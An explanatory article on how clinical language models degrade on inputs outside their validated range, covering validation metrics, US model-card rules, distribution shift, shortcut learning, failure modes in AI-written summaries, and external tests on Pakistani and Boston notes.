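# How clinical language models fail on inputs they were not validated for, and how staff can learn to notice

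## What a clinical language model is validated for, and where this is written down

A clinical language model is a computer model that reads or writes medical text. Hospitals and clinics use such models to sort notes, summarise records, answer clinical questions and draft documentation. Before a model goes into use, somebody tests it on particular kinds of notes from particular patients and hospitals. The range over which it performed adequately makes up its validated parameters, and any input outside that range is an out-of-scope input. The model may still handle such an input well, but the tests give no reason to expect that it will.

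Most of the research concerns three kinds of tool. A classifier sorts a piece of text into one of a few categories. Its developers usually take an existing language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of a single task. For example, ClinicalBERT, which Kexin Huang, Jaan Altosaar and Rajesh Ranganath described in 2019, uses the notes from a hospital stay to estimate the probability that the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. A general large language model can do many tasks. A doctor can paste a long record into ChatGPT, ask for a one-page summary, and then ask in the same window whether two of the drugs interact. An AI scribe, such as the product of the company Abridge, records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to correct and sign. It uses a speech recogniser followed by a language model, and either can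 receive input it was not tested on.

A classifier takes one kind of input and gives one kind of output, so its makers can describe fairly exactly what they tested. This is harder for a general model, which accepts any text a user types.

### Internal and external validation

Developers normally hold back part of their data during training and test the finished model on it, which is called internal validation. ClinicalBERT, for example, was trained and tested on MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The test patients were new to the model, but their notes came from the same hospital, with the same abbreviations and note-writing habits.

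External validation means testing the model on data from a place, time or group that was not included when the model was built. This is harder than internal validation because it exposes the model to distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build the model and the data it is used on. The difference can be in the patients, the notes or how the two relate.

Both kinds of test often use the same four measures. A hypothetical classifier that flags discharge summaries mentioning a fall can illustrate them. The testers give it 1,000 summaries, of which 100 mention a fall. It flags 120, and 80 of those mention a fall.

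- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model finds: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of the model's flags that are correct: 80 of 120, or 67%.
- F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67), which comes to 0.73. It drops sharply if either figure is poor.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, wherever the user sets the threshold for a flag.

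If the same classifier is moved to a hospital where only 20 summaries in 1,000 mention a fall, and it separates the two groups exactly as well as before, it finds 16 of the 20. It also wrongly flags about 44 of the other 980, the same 4.4% false positive rate as at the first hospital. Sensitivity is still 80% and AUROC is unchanged, but positive predictive value has fallen to 27% and F1 to 0.40. Nearly three in four of the flags a nurse works through are now wrong, so a performance figure is of little use without knowing which patients it came from.

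These measures suit classifiers better than models that write text. A summary is seldom right or wrong as a whole, so testers break it into separate statements. They count omissions, which are clinically relevant information in the input that is missing from the output, and fabrications, which are content that the input does not support. The share of important facts that the summary includes is a kind of sensitivity, and the share of its statements that the record supports is a kind of positive predictive value.

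### Six dimensions

The conditions a clinical language model is validated for have at least six dimensions. The right-hand column of the table describes each one for an imaginary tool that drafts discharge summaries and whose maker tested it on 600 admissions.

| Dimension | What it covers | The imaginary tool's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Age, sex, ethnicity, conditions | Adults on general medical and surgical wards |
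| Setting | Country, hospital, department | Two teaching hospitals in one US city |
| Note format | Templates, headings, length, abbreviations | Typed notes under standard headings |
| Language | The language of the notes or the speech | English |
| Data type | Typed text, coded results, scans, images, audio | Typed text, coded laboratory results, medication orders |
| Period | When the data arose | January 2024 to June 2025 |

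An input can be inside the validated range on five dimensions and outside it on the sixth. Suppose a 70-year-old woman is on a medical ward at one of the two hospitals and has tidy English notes, but the cardiologist's letter explaining her new anticoagulant is in the record as a scanned fax. She is out of scope for this tool, though nothing about her as a patient would lead anyone to suspect it.

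### Trained on, tested on, sold for

Only testing can establish what a model does well, though people often infer it from the training data. A general model's developers may have trained it on text in dozens of languages, including Spanish clinical writing. If they tested its summaries only on English notes, it is validated only for English notes. The broader training makes good performance on Spanish notes more likely but doesn't establish it. A model can also do well in a careful external test on a group that was scarce in its training data, and the test result is then better evidence than the scarcity.

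The maker's stated purpose for a model can also differ from what the model was trained and tested to do. The California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter to the federal health department, describes a case that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019. Hospitals and insurers across the United States used an algorithm to pick out patients with complex health needs for extra care. The algorithm used health costs to estimate need. Black patients often have less access to care and so cost less, which led the algorithm to underestimate how ill they were. The algorithm was a risk score, not a language model, but it shows the same kind of gap, because it estimated cost when its users wanted to know need.

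Hospitals have been poorly placed to find such gaps. When the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began asking them about commercial decision tools in August 2022, many said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they could not see how the vendor had built it. Vendors' assurances are not always reliable. Bonta cites a September 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a maker of generative AI for healthcare, over what he describes as false claims to providers about its products.

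### Where a user can look

If US law treats a product as a medical device, staff can start with the intended-use statement in its labelling. The statement tends to be short and gives the product's purpose, and usually the patients and users the maker has in mind. This intended use may be wider than what anyone tested.

A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and describes its intended uses, its performance in different groups, and the uses its developers consider out of scope. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019).

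In the United States, a version of this became a federal requirement under HTI-1, a rule published in January 2024 by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the health department that oversees the certification of record software. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. They included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, the data behind it, how its developers had validated it and how well it performed. In a leaflet on the requirements, *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC urged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

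Under the heading "cautioned out-of-scope use", the rule requires developers to describe tasks, situations or populations where users should not apply the tool and, in a second entry, to list known risks, unsuitable settings or uses, and known limitations. Training data and external validation have their own headings, so a properly completed card describes training, testing and purpose separately. However, the rule let developers state that no information on external validation was available, and none of the 31 attributes explicitly covers the format of the notes or the years they came from.

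For the imaginary discharge-summary tool, a useful version of the out-of-scope field might run like this:

> *Tasks, situations and populations.* Do not use the tool for patients under 18, for maternity or psychiatric admissions, or for stays that included intensive care, because our test set contained none. Do not use it where part of the record is a scan or a photograph, because it processes only typed text and coded data and gives no warning when it skips a page. Run a local test before using it on notes in other languages or without standard headings. *Known risks and limitations.* Drafts left out a medication change in 9 of 100 stays longer than ten days and in 15 of 500 shorter stays. Some drafts described a planned investigation as complete. We have no results for admissions after June 2025. A clinician must check every draft against the medication chart before the draft leaves the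 ward.

The field contains two kinds of caution, which call for different responses. Nobody has results for children, so it is sensible not to use the tool for them until somebody tests it. Long stays are a measured weakness, 9% against 3%, and a doctor who has seen that figure can go straight to the medication list. Nine cases is a small number, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. If the maker had written only "not for use outside the intended population", the field would be filled in but would give a ward nurse nothing to act on.

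Even the careful version leaves out cases its author did not think of, such as a note pasted into the wrong patient's record or a history taken through an interpreter. No such list can be complete, and the fewer restrictions a tool places on input, the more cases the list will miss.

### HTI-5 and the end of the federal requirement

In December 2025 the same office, then named ASTP/ONC, proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to "fully remove" the model card requirements from the criterion on decision support. The proposed rule, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying record software and revised seven, including that one.

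The office gave four reasons, and in February 2026 Bonta's letter contested each of them.

The office's strongest argument was that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use source attributes. It wrote that it knew of no public evidence that even "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one. Bonta replied that providers had told his investigators how much they needed understandable information from vendors. He also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a body of health systems and technology firms. About 90% of the more than 150 respondents to its March 2025 survey rated transparency as important, and the coalition had put its own model cards into 36 health systems. He argued that if the federal cards were hard to use, the office should improve them.

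Bonta's evidence that hospitals want the information is compatible with the office's complaint that nobody reads it. Respondents to a survey of an organisation that promotes model cards will also tend to like them. The California inquiry began more than two years before the federal cards became compulsory, so it documents the problem but not the remedy.

The office also argued that the benefits it had forecast in HTI-1 had not appeared, since no published research showed that source attributes had improved how care organisations evaluate or use AI. Bonta again pointed to demand from providers and offered no study showing a benefit, though the requirement had been in force for barely a year when the office made this argument.

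Developers of certified software had called it "unacceptable" that competitors outside the programme escaped the same oversight. Bonta pointed out that almost every acute care hospital outside the federal system and roughly three in four office-based doctors use certified software, so the standard shapes the whole market. For language models, however, the complaint was reasonable, because HTI-1 did not require a card for a general chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser or a scribe that a clinic buys separately from its record system.

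The last reason was that less paperwork would encourage innovation. Bonta argued that shared validation results speed up development, and that removal would shift work onto hospitals. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids hospitals to discriminate against patients. Regulations under it require them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, which is hard if they don't know a tool's inputs.

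ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It was much reduced from the proposal, as Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, but it still dropped the model card requirement. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, ONC removed 14 criteria instead of 34, revised seven and kept 39 intact, while dropping both the source attributes for predictive tools and the duty to manage their risks. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, not from the model cards alone. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the congressional auditor's report on the rule, says it was published on 28 October and that most of it takes effect on 28 December 2026. The model card requirement therefore still applied in early December, with about three weeks left.

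Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters answered the office's best argument by saying that the main readers of a model card are the people who choose, buy and monitor software for a hospital, not the doctor at the bedside. That seems right. Few clinicians read the technical file of an infusion pump either, but somebody in the hospital should. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to write them into its purchase contract and ask for them again each time the model is updated.

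### The FDA's discussion paper

One reason ONC gave for leaving this area was that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is responsible for the safety of algorithms. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. Much of the paper deals with the same difficulty that arose with the imaginary tool's out-of-scope field.

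Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the FDA's view that generative AI-enabled devices can accept open-ended inputs, give variable outputs and perform several subtasks, and that they change over time as developers alter models or prompts. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* lists the risks discussed in the FDA's paper, including uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use, fabrications that look authentic, and limited insight into the underlying third-party model. The agency concedes that evaluation methods designed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these products.

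A clinical language model may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, as MedTech Dive notes. The FDA's tentative answer borrows from the way the medical profession judges physicians, in which examiners test trainees on a sample of cases and supervisors watch them work. The FDA describes a "competency assessment" in two parts, benchmark tests outside the clinic and then clinical confirmation that the device performs as intended. How well this works for out-of-scope inputs depends on the sample. For example, a benchmark of clean English notes would not test how the model handles a scanned fax.

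Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the proposed risk scale. One axis runs from software that only informs to software that acts on its own, and the other measures the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the product is closely monitored afterwards. Developers of the underlying models could voluntarily file information like that in model cards with the agency, and device makers could cite it in their own applications. This information would be meant for the regulator and manufacturers rather than hospital purchasing committees.

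The paper is not binding and proposes no change of policy. It is "for discussion purposes only and does not represent draft or final guidance", according to FDA's page on it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper, and the period for answers closed on 19 October. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, because FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance only years after that.

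The paper also leaves open which generative tools count as devices. In 2024 Dexcom, a maker of glucose sensors, added a generative feature to its over-the-counter product that gives users personal wellness recommendations. The company told MedTech Dive that the feature needed no FDA submission before launch. A tool that falls outside device regulation has no FDA-reviewed intended-use statement. Once the HTI-5 rule takes effect, the tool's limits will be in writing only if the maker chooses to state them or the buyer insists.

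## Why output gets worse when the input changes

Written limits are useful because the same model can do well on one hospital's notes and badly on another's. The difference is due partly to arithmetic and partly to what the model learned in training.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

X is the input, such as the text of a note, and Y is the correct answer, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. P(X) is how often each kind of input turns up, P(Y) is how often each answer is the correct one, and P(Y | X) is the probability that an answer is correct for a particular input. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) separates three kinds of distribution shift by which of these probabilities changes. In the formulas below, P₁ describes data from a tool's development or testing, and P₂ describes the data it receives in use.

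In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same:

P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X), while P₁(Y | X) = P₂(Y | X)

Notes from another department are a common cause of worse output. In *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, the F1 score of a model for detecting abbreviations fell from 0.95 to 0.85 on notes from general medicine, probably because those notes contained abbreviations and contexts that were new to the model.

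In label shift, a condition becomes more or less common, but the notes of patients who have it look the same as before:

P₁(Y) ≠ P₂(Y), while P₁(X | Y) = P₂(X | Y)

A classifier that picks out influenza from emergency notes goes through this every winter.

In concept shift, the same text has a different correct answer:

P₁(Y | X) ≠ P₂(Y | X), while P₁(X) = P₂(X)

*Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives* points out that the abbreviation "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, morphine sulfate or mass spectrometry. The most likely meaning depends on the ward. Meanings can also change over time. In 2017, American heart associations lowered their threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, so doctors who follow them began to count 134/84 as high.

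Moving a model to a new setting tends to combine all three kinds of shift, and how a change is classified can depend on what the note includes. For example, a pulse of 130 is alarming in a resting adult but normal in a newborn. If the note gives the patient's age, moving the model to a maternity hospital is covariate shift, because the model is receiving a new kind of note. If the note doesn't give the age, the same words now have a different meaning, and no model could interpret both cases correctly from the text alone.

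These definitions apply to whole collections of notes, but a nurse or doctor deals with one at a time. Guan and colleagues call a single input that lies far outside the training data an anomaly, and treat it as a separate problem from shift. Shift usually lowers performance gradually, while one unreadable image or extreme laboratory value can lead the model to give a confident wrong answer even when its average performance is fine.

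### Two worked examples

Suppose a tool makes an error on 4% of adults' notes and 20% of children's notes. Its maker tests it on a set that is 95% adults and 5% children:

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8%

A hospital then uses it where 30% of the notes are adults' and 70% are children's:

0.30 × 4% + 0.70 × 20% = 15.2%

The error rate has more than tripled, though the tool handles each note exactly as it did before. The tool already made more errors on children's notes in the maker's test. In a set of 1,000 notes, 50 would be children's, and they would account for 10 of the 48 errors. Anyone who looked only at the total would miss this. Even someone who split the results by age would have only 50 children's notes, and 10 errors in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 33%.

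The other example concerns label shift, which is what made most of the fall classifier's flags wrong at a hospital where falls were rarer. A formula gives the size of such a drop. Take a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, which means that it correctly leaves 90% of non-cases unflagged. Its positive predictive value is:

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

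At a site where 20% of patients have the condition, the share of flagged notes that are flagged correctly is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. At a site where only 2% have it, the share is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or 16%. Unflagged notes are more reliable at the second site, where 99.8% are free of the condition, compared with 97.3% at the first. Staff who move from the first site to the second should therefore be more suspicious of a flag and less worried when there isn't one.

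A change in prevalence also upsets calibration, so a model developed at a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate may underestimate risk at one with a 20% rate. But a pathology study described later found that a large change in the input doesn't always lower performance, so testing is needed to measure any drop.

### Shortcut learning

The model might make more errors on the children's notes in the first example because those notes are harder, or because it learned a rule that happens to work for adults. During training, a model picks up any pattern that predicts the right answer in its data, whether or not the pattern has medical meaning. Relying on an incidental pattern is called shortcut learning. *Data and its (dis)contents* recounts the best-known case, a chest X-ray model that detected pneumonia partly from markers the hospital had put on the images.

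In text, the equivalent of the marker is a template phrase or an author's habit. If a hospital's heart failure clinic begins every note with "Low-salt diet reviewed", a classifier can find nearly all the heart failure patients there by that phrase and score very well on an internal test. The same classifier would miss patients at a hospital without the template, and would flag every discharged patient at a hospital that prints the phrase on all its discharge letters.

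*Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck et al., 2026) cites a study of 23,630 hospital progress notes in which only 18% of the text was typed by hand, while 46% was copied and 36% came from templates.

Clinicians' writing habits can mislead a model because hospitals send patients with particular conditions to particular clinicians. If one doctor sees most of the depressed patients and writes at length, long notes come to predict depression. *CausaLM* (2020) uses an invented note of this kind to show how a classifier could then fail on a short note with the same clinical facts. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on real notes in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*. They trained a classifier on MIMIC-III and added simulated versions of discharge summaries as other caregivers might have written them, which weakened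 the link between style and diagnosis. Precision (positive predictive value) rose by more than 7 percentage points and sensitivity by more than 8 on notes from other hospitals, but the additions brought no gain on MIMIC-III itself. A shortcut would produce this pattern, because relying on it does no harm until the notes change.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, found something similar in hospital records, using a prediction model that was not a large language model. Its AUROC was 0.865 at the hospitals that supplied the training data and 0.819 at one that didn't. A simple classifier could identify which hospital a record came from with 72% accuracy, using the model's internal representation of the patient. When the researchers penalised the model for keeping that information, accuracy at identifying the hospital fell to 40% and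 AUROC at the new hospital rose to 0.842. Differences in hospital practices therefore explained some of the loss, but about half of it remained.

Large language models also rely on shortcuts. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, could tell from the social history in patients' notes whether they used drugs. Among patients with no recorded drug use, the model wrongly reported drug use in 66% of those who drank and 29% of those who didn't. Deleting the mentions of alcohol lowered the 66% to 55%, so those mentions caused part of the error, but something else in the drinkers' notes caused more. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the error rate among drinkers from 66% to 34%.

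The practical harm from templates is less clear. Cahoon and colleagues removed templated and repeated text from notes, which shortened 1,000 patients' charts by 47% in total. On separate groups of patients, average performance at extracting facts and predicting outcomes hardly changed. This suggests models can mostly do without the removed text, at least within one health system. Reliance on templates as a shortcut would show up at another hospital, but the team did not test whether a model trained on the cleaned notes transfers better.

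External validation usually exposes a shortcut, but not if the other hospital's data contain the same pattern that the shortcut relies on. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* documents X-ray models with some shortcuts that also worked on outside data. If two hospitals use the same record software and templates, testing one hospital's tool at the other may be a weaker check than it appears.

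### Failure modes in written output

A model that writes text can go wrong in more ways than a classifier, whose errors show up as wrong labels. The table lists five important ones and shows how each might appear in the draft discharge summary of an imaginary 61-year-old man with a chest infection.

| Failure mode | In the record | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A letter halfway through gives a penicillin allergy | Nothing about allergies |
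| Fabrication | No chest X-ray | "Chest X-ray showed right lower lobe consolidation" |
| Misclassification | "MS 5 mg given for pain" | "Known multiple sclerosis" |
| Filling a gap with the typical | "Partner will collect him"; his partner is a man | "His wife will collect him" |
| Copying an upstream error | An AI-written note lists a possible lung clot that no doctor suspected | "Possible pulmonary embolism, to be investigated" |

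A language model's wording is equally smooth whether or not the content is right. When a tired junior doctor writes a poor note, it often has gaps, question marks and half-finished sentences, which prompt the next reader to take care. In an early example of smooth but incorrect output, one of the models in *Learning to Write Notes in Electronic Health Records* (2018) produced a radiology report that had plausible findings and followed the hospital's usual section titles and formatting, but got the patient's age wrong.

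**Omission.** Some information never reaches the model because it is in a scan the software can't process or because the software cuts off a long record. Other information reaches the model but has little effect on the output. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) cites research that found models recover material least reliably from the middle of long inputs. Omissions are hard to spot because a summary is supposed to leave things out. If a summary leaves out an allergy, the text still reads normally, and only someone who knows the record or looks specifically for allergies will notice.

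**Fabrication.** A language model writes by producing likely next words, and a likely sentence may not be true of the patient. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing then reward guessing. On a typical benchmark, a correct answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, so training on their preferences can reward confidence over accuracy.

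Fabrications tend to use the ordinary vocabulary of the specialty. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, small models summarised reports of clot removal after a stroke, and four of them had fabrication rates of 23% to 25%. Nearly half of the fabrications concerned which side the vessel was on, and almost a third concerned which vessel the doctors had reopened. Models probably recombine these terms wrongly because they recur throughout the reports. "Left" in place of "right" doesn't look odd to anyone who hasn't seen the scan. Rates vary between tools, and *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% in published work on medical summaries.

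**Misclassification** means that the model puts something in the wrong category, such as a past illness among current ones or a drug among the diagnoses. Shortcuts and concept shift both cause this. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) changed one word giving the patient's gender when they asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, about 16 diseases for which gender should have made no difference. Between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers changed, depending on the disease. Larger and newer models may well change their answers less often. Readers can't tell from a diagnosis on a problem list how close the model came to the opposite answer.

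**Filling gaps with typical details.** If a record lacks a detail that such documents usually contain, the words the model is most likely to produce are those that fit most patients in its training data. Feder and colleagues describe a model asked to rewrite a note in the style of a doctor who always records blood pressure. If the original note has no reading, the model may make one up. Fabricated details like this are wrong more often for some patients than for others. If a record says only that a man is married, "his wife" will usually be correct, so reviewers get used to seeing it turn out right. It is wrong mainly for patients who differ from the majority, who are also the patients most likely to have been left out of the tool's tests.

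**Copying an upstream error.** A model normally has no access to the patient, only to what other people and other software have written. Liu and colleagues took the records of 300 hospital admissions, added a hedged, unsupported diagnosis to one note in each, and had a second model summarise the stay. The added diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it seldom does. It almost always remained a "possible" diagnosis. Standard quality scores did not detectably change. A doctor reviewed 24 of the cases and thought only 14 of the added diagnoses were truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the doctor rated five of the seven as likely to prompt needless tests or a change in care.

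Checking a model's draft against the record won't catch an error that the record supports. The error can also come from the clinician. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett et al., 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult published cases. When the prompt included the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the diagnosis, the models listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The loss was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro with more reasoning. Good reasoning from a clinician raised the figure by 20.4 points, so keeping one's opinion out of the prompt can also reduce accuracy. When the model repeats a clinician's mistake, the clinician may take it for an independent second opinion.

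### Capability-based monitoring

Most of the theory above comes from models that developers trained for one task on one population. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that it doesn't carry over directly to general models. A sepsis predictor fits the patients it was trained on and will get worse as patients and practice change, so hospitals monitor it for that decline. Nobody trained a general model for sepsis or for any particular hospital. Its training text is vast and mostly undisclosed, and Kellogg, Ye and colleagues consider every clinical dataset out of distribution for it. Even if it summarises notes well, it was never fitted to a particular clinical population, so there is no reason to assume its performance will decline steadily. They expect performance to vary instead with the prompt, the setting and the age of the model's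 knowledge.

One proposal is that hospitals monitor capabilities rather than individual tasks. It lists eight: summarisation, information extraction, classification, decision support, simplification, translation, information retrieval, and safety guardrails (models that check other models). Hospitals would track all eight for accuracy, robustness to changes in input, and equity, measured by comparing results between groups of patients. Other dimensions, such as reasoning, matter only for some capabilities. Automated checks, including language models that grade other models' output, would screen large volumes of output, and people would review what the checks flag.

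The paper illustrates the benefit with an imagined hospital that uses one model for discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. Staff report missing information in each too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. Pooling the reports reveals that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and shortening the input fixes all three tools. The example is persuasive because a weakness in the underlying model should show up wherever a hospital uses it, but the paper does not test the proposal.

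The argument changes the baseline, because a hospital can't measure how far its notes have drifted from training data that only the developer has seen. But P₁ in the formulas can equally be the data somebody tested the tool on, which a vendor can describe. Neither worked example used any facts about training. If a general model makes errors on 4% of adults' notes and 20% of children's, a children's ward will get bad results whatever the model was trained on.

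Evidence also suggests that broad training does not make a model equally good for everyone. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned general models on one group's prompts and compared each with a model fine-tuned on prompts from the group that supplied the test questions. The mismatched model lost about 88% of comparisons between user groups, and about the same share between regions. For prompts from a later period it lost 44%, though in that test the two models shared much of their training data. By the study's main measure, prompts differed less between user groups than between regions or periods, yet the losses were as heavy as between regions, so measuring how different the inputs look would have been a poor guide to performance. The percentages themselves don't transfer to hospitals, because the models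 were small, the prompts were everyday chatbot requests, and a lost comparison means a worse answer, not necessarily a wrong one.

Kellogg and colleagues accept much of this. They expect a language model to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict, and they say that monitoring cannot replace evaluation before use. Pooling results can also hide a problem in one group, as in the first worked example, where the average was 4.8% but the rate among children was 20%. Comparing groups guards against this only if the group is already in the data and somebody has checked enough of its notes.

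A hospital that wants to extend a tool from adults to children therefore needs to test it on children's notes first. A small test would be enough to detect a gap as wide as the one in the example. A clinician who checked 100 notes would expect about 4 errors at the adult rate and about 20 at the children's rate, and random variation would rarely obscure a difference that large. But a clinician who checked only 100 notes could easily miss a rise from 4% to 6%, or a dangerous error that occurs once in 500 notes.

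## Retrospective tests on other hospitals' notes and other patient groups

The least expensive way to validate a model externally is to run it on old notes. A research team takes stored records from a new hospital or patient group, removes names and other identifiers, and has clinicians label each note with the correct answers. The team then runs the model on the notes and counts how often its answers match the labels. Researchers call this a retrospective test because the patients' care is already over, so the model can't affect it.

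Most papers report one score on notes like those the model was trained on and another on the new notes. The second score may be lower because the new notes differ from the training notes, or because they are harder for any model. Training the same model on some of the new notes and then testing it on the others helps to distinguish these causes. If this local training barely improves the score, the move to new notes probably did little harm.

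### Notes from Pakistan

*Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) reports all three scores. The notes came from Shaukat Khanum, a cancer hospital in Lahore whose network covers 70 Pakistani cities. Six clinicians labelled 200 notes, each from a different patient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Fifty were discharge summaries and 150 were SOAP notes, which have the headings subjective, objective, assessment and plan.

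The team tested four small medical models: GatorTron, BioMegatron, BioBERT and a ClinicalBERT (not the readmission predictor of the same name). They fine-tuned each one on public collections of labelled US notes, then tested it on other US notes and on the Pakistani ones. They then repeated this with fine-tuning on Pakistani notes.

The two tasks were concept extraction and question answering. In concept extraction, the model marks every phrase in a note that names a problem, a test or a treatment. In question answering, it uses the note to answer a question about the patient. The team scored these answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference answer, even if other words come between them. The usual version divides the length of this sequence by the length of each answer, then combines the two fractions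 in the way F1 combines precision and recall.

Suppose the reference answer is "metformin 500 mg twice daily". The answer "metformin 500 mg daily" gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.89 even though it halves the dose, while the correct answer "500 mg of metformin two times a day" gets 0.31. A low score can therefore mean that an answer is wrong or only that it is worded differently.

The table gives the F1 for concept extraction and the ROUGE-L for question answering. "Local" means after fine-tuning on Pakistani notes.

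| Model | F1, US notes | F1, Pakistani notes | F1, Pakistani notes, local | ROUGE-L, US notes | ROUGE-L, Pakistani notes | ROUGE-L, Pakistani notes, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

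Without local training, F1 fell by 0.15 to 0.26 and ROUGE-L by 0.35 to 0.64. Local training recovered most of the loss in every case, but no model returned to its US score. The Pakistani notes may have been harder, or the remaining gap may come from the amount of training data, since the US collections held nearly nine times as many labelled words. The pattern was the same in a finer version of the extraction task, which used nine labels for medication details such as dose, route and side effects. F1 fell from 0.94–0.96 on US notes to about 0.78 on Pakistani notes, and local training raised it to 0.86–0.91.

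On the Pakistani notes, the models wrongly marked phrases more often than they missed them. BioMegatron's sensitivity fell from 0.87 to 0.77, but its positive predictive value fell further, from 0.86 to 0.66, so about a third of the phrases it marked were wrong. Accuracy, the share of all words labelled correctly, would have hidden most of this, because most words in a note belong to no concept and are easy to leave unmarked. GatorTron's accuracy on the Pakistani notes was 89%, but its F1 was 0.58. A buyer who sees only such a tool's accuracy should also ask for its sensitivity, positive predictive value and F1.

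Some of the recovery may come from learning the labellers' conventions rather than from adapting to Pakistani patients or doctors. Every team of labellers has its own conventions, such as whether to mark "severe chest pain" or only "chest pain", and how fully to word an answer. A model trained on the Lahore team's labels learns these conventions along with the notes, and both raise its score.

The team also ran ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, a model from 2022) without any fine-tuning, and it did better on the Pakistani notes than on the US ones. In question answering, its ROUGE-L was 0.74 on the Pakistani notes and 0.63 on the US notes. The 0.74 beat all four medical models before local training but did not beat any of them afterwards. ChatGPT's reported F1 of 0.91 for concepts on the Pakistani notes probably can't be compared with the fine-tuned models' lower scores. The paper reports identical sensitivity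 and accuracy in all four of ChatGPT's extraction tests, which happens when someone averages over every word, including the easy ones that belong to no concept. The medical models' figures don't show this pattern. Hasheminasab and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's broader training made it less sensitive to local style, but they call this speculation.

### Birth notes and discharge summaries

Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, built a classifier for the way clinicians describe patients. It takes a short excerpt around a loaded word such as "noncompliant" or "pleasant" and labels the use of the word as stigmatising, privileging or neutral. The team trained several versions on notes about births at Mount Sinai in New York. The best, built on GatorTron, had an F1 of 0.96 on other birth notes and 0.66 on discharge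 summaries from a Boston hospital. No version did better than 0.68 in Boston. (The paper's summary speaks of a 44% drop, but the best version's scores work out at 31%.)

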